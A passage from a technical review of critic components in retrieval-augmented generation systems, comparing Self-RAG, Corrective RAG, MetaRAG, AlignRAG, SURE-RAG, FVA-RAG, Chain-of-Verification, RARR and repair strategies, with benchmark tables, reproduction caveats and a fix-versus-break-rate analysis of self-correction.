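| Test (7B models, 2023) | Same training pairs, no tokens | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, 1,399 questions on obscure subjects: accuracy | 48.7 | 54.9 |
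| PubHealth, true-or-false health claims: accuracy | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| Biographies: FActScore | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| ASQA, long answers: reference answers found | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| ASQA: citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 |
| ASQA: citation recall | 7.5 | 67.8 |

PopQA and ASQA were scored by matching strings against reference answers. For PopQA and the biographies, Self-RAG used up to ten passages, including five from a web search. For ASQA, it used five.

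On ASQA, Self-RAG's citations improved greatly while its accuracy fell slightly. Most of the citation gain probably reflects small models learning to cite at all, since ChatGPT with retrieval reached a citation precision of 65.1 and a recall of 76.6 without reflection tokens. ChatGPT also found 40.7% of the reference answers, more than Self-RAG did.

Self-RAG stayed closer to its retrieved passages than the models it was compared with. Asai and colleagues found that only 2% of its correct answers to PopQA and another set of factual questions were missing from the retrieved text, against 15% to 20% for the other models. The 7B version also scored slightly higher than the 13B version on biographies, which they attributed to the smaller model's shorter, more closely grounded outputs.

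The ablations used variants trained on 50,000 examples. Leaving out either the passages or the critic's labels during training led to much lower scores across the tests. Using only the top-ranked passage led to much lower scores on PopQA and ASQA, and removing the support score from the search hurt performance on ASQA. Giving support more weight improved citation precision but lowered a measure of fluency.

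Later papers re-ran Self-RAG as a baseline, which is a weaker test than a full reproduction. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applied Self-RAG's procedure to an ordinary Llama 2 7B that had not been trained to use the reflection tokens. Accuracy was 29.0% on PopQA, compared with 50.5% for plain RAG with the same model, and 0.7% on PubHealth. Self-RAG therefore depends on its training, which matters when a later paper imitates it with prompts.

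A newer base model did not help Self-RAG much either. In *ALIGNRAG*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) quote a PopQA accuracy of 55.8% from an earlier paper for a Self-RAG built on Llama 3 8B. In their own runs, Llama 3.1 8B reached 65.0% just by reasoning step by step over five passages. The two set-ups may differ in more than the critic, but Self-RAG's 2023 advantage over plain RAG may not carry over to newer models.

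### Corrective RAG

Yan and colleagues use a separate critic that evaluates retrieved passages before the writer drafts anything. They trained this critic, T5-large (0.77 billion parameters), on PopQA questions outside the test set. Passages from the Wikipedia article about a question's subject served as positive examples, and other retrieved passages as negative ones. The critic scores each passage separately against the question, from −1 to 1. The system then compares the scores with two thresholds to choose its next step.

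- Correct: at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, drops those below −0.5, and gives the writer the best five.
- Incorrect: every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all, has ChatGPT turn the question into keywords, and searches the web, preferring Wikipedia. It filters the results with the same evaluator.
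- Ambiguous: anything else. The writer gets both the filtered passages and the filtered web text.

The thresholds for PopQA were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded its passages only when the evaluator rated all of them as almost certainly useless. Yan and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error for each dataset, and a developer with a new collection would have to do the same.

Accuracy on PopQA rose from 50.5% to 54.9% with Llama 2 7B as the writer and ten retrieved passages per question, and from 52.8% to 59.8% with Self-RAG's trained model as the writer. Self-RAG's own procedure scored 54.9%. Its sentence-by-sentence checking did better on biographies, however, with a FActScore of 81.2 against 74.1. Combining the two methods gave 61.8% on PopQA and a FActScore of 86.2 on biographies. The largest reported gain, from 39.0% to 75.6% on PubHealth, is harder to interpret because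 Yan and colleagues found that plain Llama 2 often failed that test by not answering "true" or "false".

The evaluator's three-way decision contributed less than the filtering. With Llama 2 as the writer, merging or removing any one of the three actions lowered the PopQA score by at most 1.7 points. Removing the step that filters strips lowered it by 5.1 points, to slightly below plain RAG. Adding the web text to plain RAG raised its score from 50.5% to 52.2%, so the extra source could account for more than a third of the full system's 4.4-point gain over plain RAG.

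*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system with the original evaluator, but used a different small model, Phi-3-mini, to write the answers and searched Wikipedia instead of Google. On 1,385 PopQA questions, again scored by string matching, the rebuilt system without the Wikipedia search was 54.4% accurate, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG. But plain RAG was given only the top passage, while the rebuilt system could use several, and each figure comes from a single run.

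Adding the Wikipedia search lowered overall accuracy to 53.2%, even though accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 19.3% to 23.0%. That rise alone should have added a percentage point to the total, so accuracy on the other questions must have fallen.

Yalavarthi also examined which words most affected the evaluator's scores in nine examples. The evaluator seemed mostly to check whether names in the question appeared in the passage. It gave a low score to a correct passage about who directed *Titanic*, perhaps because its training questions included few film titles. It labeled 88.3% of the questions on a school science test "ambiguous". For PopQA's questions about people's religion, it most often gave the label "correct", but the system answered only 5% of them correctly, because a passage about the right person may not mention their religion.

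### Deciding when to search again

Some questions need several searches, so a critic may also have to decide when the system has retrieved enough information. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková, 2026) tested two systems that make this decision in different ways.

MetaRAG drafts an answer and compares it with one from a small question-answering model. If the two differ too much, a prompted critic assesses whether the model's own knowledge is sufficient, an entailment classifier checks the passages, and the system looks for common reasoning errors. It then searches with a new query or revises its reasoning, for up to five rounds. SIM-RAG uses a trained two-billion-parameter critic only to decide whether to stop searching.

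The study used GPT-3.5, retrieved five passages per search, and scored answers by exact match on 500 questions from each of two datasets. MetaRAG's gains over plain RAG were considerably smaller than first reported.

| Dataset | Plain RAG → MetaRAG, original | Plain RAG → MetaRAG, reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24.6 → 37.8 | 30.8 → 34.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.8 → 42.8 | 28.9 → 33.4 |

When Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková replicated the experiments, the baselines scored higher than in the original paper and MetaRAG scored lower. The researchers didn't have the original baseline prompts, question samples or way of combining two search methods, and GPT-3.5 had changed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. MetaRAG still had the best exact-match scores, and they conclude that it outperforms every baseline. However, FLARE, which searches when the writer is uncertain and has no separate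 critic, came within 0.6 points of its exact-match score on HotpotQA (33.6) and had a higher word-overlap score on 2WikiMultiHopQA (40.4 against 38.9).

Invoking the critic more often did not give MetaRAG better answers. At the original similarity threshold, it invoked its critic 3.2 times per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and scored 33.4. A lower threshold reduced this to 1.5 times and raised the score to 38.1, but lowering the threshold further reduced the score to 35.4. These tests all used the same 500 questions, so the best setting's advantage may be partly due to chance.

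SIM-RAG's trained critic failed when another component changed. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, SIM-RAG scored 43.1 on HotpotQA and MetaRAG scored 41.5. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková then added a reranker, a model that reorders search results to put the most relevant first. Depending on the reranker, MetaRAG's score rose to between 43.6 and 46.7, while SIM-RAG's fell to between 18.7 and 21.4. The researchers suggest that the critic was fitted to one particular retriever's passages, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately. In any case, a team that upgrades its search engine should retest a trained critic.

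### A critic trained on contrasting answers

Wei and colleagues worked on a different problem, in which the writer has the right passage but reasons badly from it. Their system, AlignRAG, uses a critic that writes comments instead of giving scores. To train it, they took 10,000 questions, 2,000 from each of five datasets, and had Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Qwen2.5 0.5B answer each from the same passages. A language model then compared the two answers and used the passages to write a critique of the weaker one. The critic is Llama 3.1 8B trained to produce such critiques. In use, it reads the question, passages and draft and writes a critique, and the writer revises the draft in response.

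The training is meant to reduce a model's bias towards its own answers. A natural baseline is therefore Self-Refine, in which the writer criticises and revises its own draft. All systems in this comparison used five passages, and those that revise did so once. The figures are scores based on reference answers, averaged over the five datasets that supplied the training questions.

| Writer | Plain RAG | Self-Refine | AlignRAG |
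|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 57.8 | 60.6 |

The trained critic gained 2 to 4 points over self-critique. For Llama, the critic and the writer started from the same model, and self-critique added almost nothing while the trained critic added nearly 3 points, so the training seems to matter. An ablation also suggests this, since an untrained critic helped a little, training only on critiques of weak answers helped more, and training on contrasting pairs helped most. But InstructRAG, which trains the writer and has no critic, averaged 60.2, 61.7 and 60.4 on the same three models, so the critic's advantage over it was between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

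The gains were less even on two datasets outside the critic's training. Adding the critic to InstructRAG raised accuracy there by 8.5 points with Qwen2.5 14B, 2.1 with the 7B version and 1.0 with Llama. The 14B model started with lower accuracy than the 7B one, so the critic may partly have corrected a problem specific to that model. Wei and colleagues also tested up to five rounds of revision, and accuracy usually rose but sometimes fell after too many. *Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Wei, 2025), a later version of the paper, adds a variant that determines when to stop revising.

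AlignRAG is designed to keep reasoning consistent with the evidence, but these scores measure whether the final answer is right, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more faithful.

### Declining when the evidence is insufficient

A passage can be relevant to an answer without fully supporting it. Suppose a user asks which country the sponsor of the invented trial comes from, and the draft says Denmark. One retrieved page describes a Danish drug company, but no page says that this company sponsored the trial. A critic that scores each passage separately and takes the highest score may accept the answer. Averaging the scores can hide a contradiction, because a single page that contradicts the draft may barely change the average when several others are neutral.

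SURE-RAG, the system that Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, describe, tries to judge the passages as a set. A small classifier first estimates the probability that each passage supports, refutes or is neutral towards each claim in the draft. The system summarises these estimates in features such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of conflict between passages. A logistic regression turns the features into probabilities for three labels: supported, refuted and insufficient. The system answers only if the most probable label is "supported" and

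s = P(supported) − β·u ≥ τ,

where u measures uncertainty, including disagreement and missing coverage, and β and τ come from a development set. Otherwise it declines.

Qiu and colleagues tested the critic, SURE-RAG, on its own, without a model writing answers. They built 4,026 examples from HotpotQA by removing a necessary fact, substituting related or irrelevant passages, or changing the answer so that the passages contradicted it. SURE-RAG reached an F1 score of 0.895, averaged over the three labels, compared with 0.652 for averaging the same classifier's scores. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, reached 0.728 on a matched sample. A simpler classifier that read all the passages together reached 0.889, so SURE-RAG's main advantage over that classifier is that people can inspect its features.

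SURE-RAG's performance depended partly on retrieval scores created along with the benchmark. Without them, its score fell to 0.837, below the simpler classifier's.

If the system answers only the 30% of questions it is most confident about, 16.4% of those answers lack sufficient evidence, compared with 25.9% with averaged scores. When it answers 70% of questions, the figures are 54.6% and 53.5%. The benchmark's design partly explains the narrower gap, because a system that has to answer 70% of questions must include many whose evidence was deliberately spoiled.

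SURE-RAG also lost its advantage on more natural material. On HaluBench, a collection of answers labelled for hallucination, its F1 for detecting bad answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues take this to show that detecting insufficient evidence and detecting hallucinations are distinct problems. It could equally mean that a classifier trained on artificially damaged evidence does not transfer well, and their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

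### Searching for evidence against the draft

A search based on the user's question can inherit its mistakes. Someone who asks about the health benefits of eating glass may get pages that mention health benefits and glass. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) proposes a system that retrieves passages and drafts an answer as usual, then writes a query to find evidence that the draft is wrong. A classifier estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. If the probability is at least 0.5 for any passage, the model rewrites the answer using the original and new passages.

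The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o wrote all the answers and judged them against the reference answers. Each system could search a fixed store of text at most twice, retrieving three passages each time. FVA-RAG scored 79.8% with the ordinary store and 80.1% with one enriched with counter-evidence. Self-RAG scored 71.1% and 72.2%, and Corrective RAG scored 71.4% and 73.9%.

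Both baselines imitate the original systems by prompting GPT-4o. The Self-RAG baseline has the model grade its passages and its draft, but it has no trained reflection tokens or scored search over sentences. The Corrective RAG baseline cannot search the web when its passages are poor, because its fallback search uses the same fixed store. Using one model throughout removes differences in model ability from the comparison, but the results are weak evidence of how well the original trained systems perform.

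Ravishankara reports that, with the enriched store, FVA-RAG correctly answered 124 questions that the imitation of Self-RAG got wrong, and incorrectly answered 60 that the imitation got right. These counts compare two systems, whereas fix and break rates would require comparing FVA-RAG's own drafts with its revisions.

The breakdown by category suggests that the counter-search did not produce all of the gain. On 21 questions about myths and fairytales, FVA-RAG revised about 5 answers but answered 18 correctly, compared with 10 for the imitation of Self-RAG. On 26 questions about the paranormal, it revised 6 answers and answered 8 more correctly than the imitation did. Even if every revision corrected a wrong answer, some of the gain must already have been present in the drafts. The comparison has no plain RAG baseline, which would have helped to explain this.

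TruthfulQA also favours the method because its questions are chosen to elicit false beliefs, which a search for refutations might expose. When the draft is true, the same search can find a mistaken page and lead the system to reject the draft.

### What the critics see and what they can change

| System | What the critic sees | What it can change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | One passage and one candidate sentence | Whether to search, and which sentence to keep | 0.74 s per question (plain RAG: 0.36 s) |
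| Corrective RAG | The question and one passage, with no draft | What the writer reads, and whether to search the web | 0.51 s (plain RAG: 0.36 s) |
| SIM-RAG | The evidence gathered so far | Whether to search again | 6.5 model calls, 7.2 s (plain RAG: 1 call, 0.5 s) |
| MetaRAG | The draft, the passages and another model's answer | The next query, the reasoning and the answer | 14.9 model calls, 47.9 s (plain RAG: 1 call, 0.5 s) |
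| AlignRAG | The question, the passages and the whole draft | The whole draft | A critique and a rewrite per round |
| SURE-RAG | Each claim with each passage, then a summary of all the scores | Whether to answer | One pass of a small classifier per claim and passage |
| FVA-RAG | The draft and passages found by searching against it | The whole draft | A second search, classifier passes, and a rewrite for 24% to 29% of questions |

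The times come from different hardware and models, so only comparisons with the plain RAG figure in the same row are meaningful. Yan and colleagues timed only generation for Self-RAG and Corrective RAG, leaving out retrieval, which for Corrective RAG can include a web search.

The SIM-RAG and MetaRAG figures are for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková label their token counts and times "per request", but the token counts appear to be per question, because 30,000 tokens would not fit in one request to a model with a 16,000-token limit, and the reported costs match per-question counts. The times are presumably per question too. Running the 500 questions cost $1.30 with plain RAG, $21.30 with SIM-RAG and $37.66 with MetaRAG. MetaRAG cost about 29 times as much as plain RAG and answered 3.4 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

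Critics that use less compute tend to have less information to work with. Corrective RAG's evaluator runs before there is a draft, so it cannot detect when the writer model misreads a good passage, which is the fault AlignRAG was designed to correct. But AlignRAG's critic works only with the passages it is given. If the outdated register page is the only one retrieved, neither that critic nor SURE-RAG is likely to flag the March date, and Corrective RAG's evaluator would probably approve the page because it names the right trial. FVA-RAG searches again after drafting the March date, so it might find the press notice about the extension.

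## Checking and repairing a finished answer

Many systems check and repair an answer after a model has finished writing it. One of them, FVA-RAG, searches for evidence against its own draft. Two early designs introduced most of the steps these systems use, but both were built on models that are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) used a single model, Llama 65B, to draft an answer, write questions that could expose mistakes in the draft, answer those questions, and then use the results to write a final answer. In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates the question of where she was born, answers Chicago, and leaves her out of the final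 list.

The model could already give her birthplace correctly but didn't use that fact when writing the list. On similar questions built from the Wikidata database, only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were correct, yet it correctly answered about 70% of the checking questions about individual names. The two figures come from different tasks, but the gap helps explain how a model can correct itself without new information.

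The checker should not see the draft while it answers. A language model tends to repeat what is in its input, so a draft that places Clinton's birth in New York makes "New York" a more probable answer to the checking question. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions. One wrote the questions and answers in a single prompt that included the draft, and the other answered each question in a separate prompt without the draft.

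| Test (Llama 65B, 2023) | Draft | Checked with draft in view | Checked with draft hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata: precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories: precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several answers: F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Biographies: FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every test, but on all except the category lists, more than half of the total gain appeared even with the draft visible.

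The wording of a question can also reveal the draft's claim, as in "Did the trial close in March?" On the category lists, yes-or-no questions led to a precision of 0.19, against 0.22 for open questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT agreed with the fact stated in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong.

The model has to see the draft again to compare it with the new answers. Giving that comparison its own prompt raised the biography score from 63.7 to 71.4, a larger gain than hiding the draft had produced.

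The repairs also removed correct content. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the scores suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and supported ones only from 9.3 to 8.8, which is a good trade. The Wikidata lists lost a larger share of their correct content. In the most precise version, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small.

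None of these experiments used retrieval, so they tested intrinsic self-correction. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers when it has no external data. Hiding the draft from the model doesn't help if the mistake comes from the model's weights.

### RARR

A year earlier, *RARR* (Gao, Dai et al., 2022) introduced a checker that looks for outside evidence. Given a passage written by any model, RARR uses PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, to write questions that cover its content. For each question, it fetches five web pages and keeps the most relevant four-sentence snippet. PaLM then works out the answers that the passage and the snippet imply. If they differ, it edits the passage to agree with the snippet, changing as little else as possible.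 RARR rejects very large edits.

The wording of the search matters here for the same reason as in Chain-of-Verification. One passage stated that California produces the most peaches. Searching with that sentence returned an article that supported it, but searching with the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

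Gao and colleagues had annotators rate both attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, and whether the edited passage kept the original's intent. They used both ratings because a system could achieve full attribution by replacing the passage with the text of any retrieved page. They compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and gave both the same evidence.

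| Passages (150 of each kind) | EFEC: attribution | EFEC: intent kept | RARR: attribution | RARR: intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0% | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0% | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6% |
| Dialogue replies | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7% | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6% |

EFEC scores higher on attribution in every row, largely because it often cut a passage to one sentence. For example, one answer named the head of an Indian pay commission and dated the commission's start to 2014 and its report to 2016. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 to match the evidence, while EFEC cut everything except the 2014 start date. The annotators gave both edits full marks for attribution.

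Some loss of text is probably unavoidable, but it needn't be large. When the researchers edited 30 factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, the edited answers scored 88% on preservation.

RARR changes a claim only when it finds evidence that contradicts it. As a result, it left unchanged 90% of the factual answers that were already almost fully supported. But it also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, and some of those are made up.

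A retrieved page that disagrees with an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong either. One passage correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. It also corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four in another passage, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. Overall, RARR's edits made short answers drawn from the factual passages roughly 5% more accurate, but made yes-or-no answers drawn from the chains of reasoning slightly less accurate.

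### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

Many critics in RAG systems flag any claim that the source fails to support, even if nothing contradicts it. They flag far more claims than RARR would, so what the system does with them matters more. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared four treatments of the same answers from RAGTruth, the dataset in which annotators marked unsupported passages.

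A detector trained from Llama 2 13B first picked out answers with unsupported content. It flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. Annotators had found unsupported content in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector also missed 203 faulty answers, so these were not repaired. It came from the best of five training runs, and a more typical run would probably have selected a noisier set.

A rule-based program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. The critic, Qwen-2.5-32B, then judged whether the source supported each one. The system took the probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, and flagged the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50. The treatments were:

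- leave the answer untouched;
- delete every flagged claim;
- replace each flagged claim with the fragment of source text that overlaps with it most, or delete the claim if that fragment fails a check;
- have a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, rewrite each flagged claim, and fall back on replacement and then deletion if the rewrite fails.

The check rejects new text containing numbers, dates or names that do not appear in the source, and the critic must also accept the edited claim.

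One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible 15-year sentence but no arrest date, and the critic put the probability of support at 0.00. Deleting the claim removed both details. Replacement and rewriting kept only the supported detail, producing "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison" and "She could face 15 years in prison", respectively.

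Replacement could also substitute an unrelated claim. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's classy, casual ambience with a sentence complaining that the menu was scattered. The measures of retained content count this as a claim kept.

Three models then judged all four versions of every answer. Each model marked any spans it judged unsupported, and an answer with at least one marked span counted as hallucinatory. The table combines the published figures with a few calculated from them.

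| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims remaining | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text remaining | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Hallucinatory according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinatory according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinatory according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

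All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order. Deletion lowered judged hallucination most but kept the least text, while rewriting lowered it least and kept the most. Under Llama, the small difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. Mulakkayala and colleagues decline to call any treatment the best, since that depends on how much readers value the content that deletion removes.

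The treatments differ less than their names suggest, because the rewriting treatment deleted more than half of the flagged claims. Of the 3,014 claims, it rewrote 913, replaced 459 and deleted 1,642. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a system rewrote nearly every flagged claim.

Results also varied by task. Most of the 916 answers turned structured data into prose, and only 134 answered questions. The critic's confidence was much lower on those 134, and it flagged 49.6% of their claims, compared with 34.3% in summaries. Deletion lowered the share that Qwen judged hallucinatory by 48.5 percentage points on question answering, but by 33.9 points on the data descriptions that dominate the averages. Figures for a question-answering system will therefore probably differ from the overall ones, and such a system might need a different threshold.

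### How much the judge matters

Rewriting lowered the hallucination rate by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Deletion lowered it by 39.2, 26.1 and 4.3 points, respectively. With only one judge, repair could appear very effective or almost ineffective.

Qwen-2.5-32B was both critic and evaluator, which makes its evaluation circular. The reductions are larger under Qwen, as one would expect from this overlap, but that doesn't prove bias.

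A simpler possible explanation for Gemma's tiny reduction is that it flagged over 94% of answers in every condition, including after deletion, so its rate had little room to fall. The scoring rule makes this worse, because an answer with three marked faults still counts as hallucinatory after a repair removes two of them. Counting faults per answer might have shown improvement that can't be seen in Gemma's yes-or-no labels.

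Comparing the judges with the annotators gives little reason to trust any one judge's percentages. The annotators found unsupported content in 80.8% of the untouched answers, while every judge found it in over 90%. Of the 176 answers in which the annotators found no unsupported content, Qwen also found none in 25.6%, Llama in 21.6% and Gemma in 2.3%. The judges didn't agree well with each other either (Cohen's kappa between 0.07 and 0.48).

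Qwen's verdicts as judge were inconsistent even with its own verdicts as critic. After deletion, the only claims left were ones it had accepted as critic, yet as judge it still found something unsupported in 54.4% of the answers. As critic it assessed one claim at a time, while as judge it searched a whole answer for faults, which may lead to more objections. Deletion may also have left sentences that were misleading without their neighbours.

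### Edits to answers that had nothing wrong

The Leiden researchers also compared the critic's verdicts with the annotators' marks for the 6,921 claims they could match to positions in the original text. The critic flagged 2,584 of these claims and was right about 1,035, a precision of 0.40 at a recall of 0.86.

The critic's AUROC of 0.88 is decent by the usual standard, but most of its flags were wrong because only 17% of the claims overlapped with something the annotators had marked. A stricter cut-off would not have solved the problem. Flagging only claims with a support probability below 0.10 would have raised precision to 0.46 and lowered recall to 0.79.

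If the annotations are correct, then by these counts deletion raises the share of matched claims that have support from 83% to 96%, but it also removes 27% of the supported ones.

The system also edits answers in which the annotators marked no fault. The detector flagged 176 of these clean answers, and the system edited 83.5% of them. When the repair method was deletion, each edited answer lost 2.7 claims on average. The detector passed the other 1,581 clean answers unedited, so the system edited about 8% of clean answers across the whole test set. A developer who skipped the detector and ran the critic on every answer would presumably edit many more.

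Mulakkayala and colleagues can't tell whether these edits did damage. If the annotations are complete, the system removed good content. But annotators overlook things, and the three judges flagged between 74% and 98% of these same answers before any repair, so some of the edits may have removed real faults. The judges' ratings can't resolve this because the judges flag nearly everything and often disagree. The amount of text retained can't resolve it either, because it is only a count of characters. Someone would have to read the answers before and after repair to find out, but the study had no human evaluation of whether they were complete, helpful or fluent.

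*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) provides more direct evidence that correction can introduce errors. Its system uses European cardiology guidelines to answer questions, checks the claims with a verifier, and rewrites those the verifier refutes, repeating the process if necessary. In an audit of 160 cases, the system corrected 38 of 59 true hallucinations. In 15 other cases, the verifier refuted a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into an error.

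The verifier flagged no claims in 96% to 99% of final answers, but the final answers still contained 49 genuine errors, 17 of them introduced by corrections. The audit also found 11 claims that were medically defensible but had no support in the guidelines the system could search. The system weakened these claims until the verifier no longer flagged them, which is safe but leaves the reader with less information.

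### What human raters found

A few small studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people to rate repaired text. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of them because it counts correct claims lost as well as mistakes fixed. Its critic splits an answer into claims and fetches three Google results for each. It then estimates the probability that each claim is true, using all the relations of support and contradiction between claims and results. A rewriter receives the claims that score 0.5 or less, along with evidence about the false ones.

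The human evaluation covered 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones. The system corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims. It preserved 60.9% of the correct ones and failed to preserve 27.7%, with the rest only partly preserved or invalid. In the average answer, it fixed about 1.6 mistakes and lost or altered 1.2 correct claims. Dropping a correct claim doesn't make it false, so the share of correct claims turned into errors is probably lower than 27.7%, but the trade-off is still much less favourable than the fix rate alone suggests. A rating of whole answers would have missed this, as the raters found 96.7% of the corrected answers fully relevant to the question, up from 90% of the originals.

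FactCorrector raised precision by an average of 0.21 across four open models, but the tool that measured precision was also FactCorrector's critic. Prompting the same models to correct the answers from memory raised precision by 0.17. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar content in training, since the questions came from a public Reddit forum.

A model told to correct a claim will often change it whether or not it is wrong. The system was also tested on 100 true claims, each paired with one supporting and one contradicting text, where the right response was to change nothing. According to a separate judge, DeepSeek-3.2, the claim kept its meaning in 87 cases with Mixtral as the underlying model, 78 with Granite and 60 with Llama. Prompting models to correct the claims from memory was far worse and preserved the meaning of at most 30.

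In *AgenticSum*, Piya and Beheshti (2026) report much larger improvements in human ratings. They had 23 people compare ordinary summaries of three clinical notes with summaries from a system that checks each sentence against the note and revises the weak ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average severity of hallucination was 3.7 to 4.1 for the ordinary summaries and 1.9 to 2.1 for the system's. Three notes is a small sample, even with 23 raters. The system also shortens the note before summarizing it, so the ratings don't measure the effect of repair alone. Every ordinary summary contained hallucinations, so the comparison could not show how repair affects a summary without them.

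The survey in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) also couldn't measure how often repair damages a correct summary, because all ten news summaries it used contained errors. Its 25 participants, all graduate students in computer science, saw each summary with one version repaired by Chain-of-Verification and another by RARR. The main purpose was to test whether two automatic metrics agreed with people.

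None of these three evaluations compares deletion with rewriting, so it is unknown which of the Leiden treatments readers would prefer. Mulakkayala and colleagues propose a blinded study in which people rate all four versions of an answer for factual support, completeness, helpfulness and fluency.

A developer can also avoid the choice by showing readers the critic's verdict instead of acting on it. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić et al., 2026) describes a biomedical search engine that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against its cited abstract, so users can see where a claim came from and whether the source supports it. With a critic as imprecise as the one in the Leiden study, about three in five warnings would be false alarms, but readers would still have the whole answer and could check the sources themselves.

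## Testing whether the critique caused the gain

Revision usually corrects some errors and introduces others, as the audit of the cardiology system showed. A critic's effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many answers were right before revision.

### Why the starting accuracy matters

Suppose a share a of a system's answers are right before revision. Revision makes a share f of the wrong answers right (the fix rate) and a share b of the right answers wrong (the break rate). Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so

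change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab.

If the critique fixes 25% of wrong answers (f = 0.25) and breaks 5% of right ones (b = 0.05), a system that starts at 80% accuracy gains 5 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 1 point. A system that starts at 90% gains 2.5 points and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 2. With the same rates, the stronger system loses accuracy because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break.

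Revision helps only if the initial accuracy a is below f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers the critic fixes and b is the share of right answers it breaks. That threshold is 0.83 here. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as f > b · a/(1 − a). The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a critic that breaks more than one in 19 right answers does net harm even if it fixes every wrong one.

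In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates by asking models the same question again after they had answered it. The table shows two of their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its last column gives f/(f + b).

| Model (2024) | Accuracy before → after | Fix rate | Break rate | Helps below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% → 78.1% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
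| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% → 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% |

Llama looks like the better self-corrector mostly because it started with lower accuracy. The rates at which GPT-4 Turbo corrected wrong answers and made right ones wrong would have raised a 71% system by almost 5 points, while Llama's rates would have lowered a 93.6% system by about 5.

Changing the prompt tends to raise or lower both rates together. Averaged over three tests, asking Llama 3 8B again gave a fix rate of 29% and a break rate of 9%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered them to 15% and 4%, while one that stressed criticism raised them to 49% and 32%. The critical prompt fixes the most errors, but by the formula it raises accuracy only for systems that start below about 60%.

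The rates may also change when a developer switches to a better model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is less likely to fix. In its data, calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

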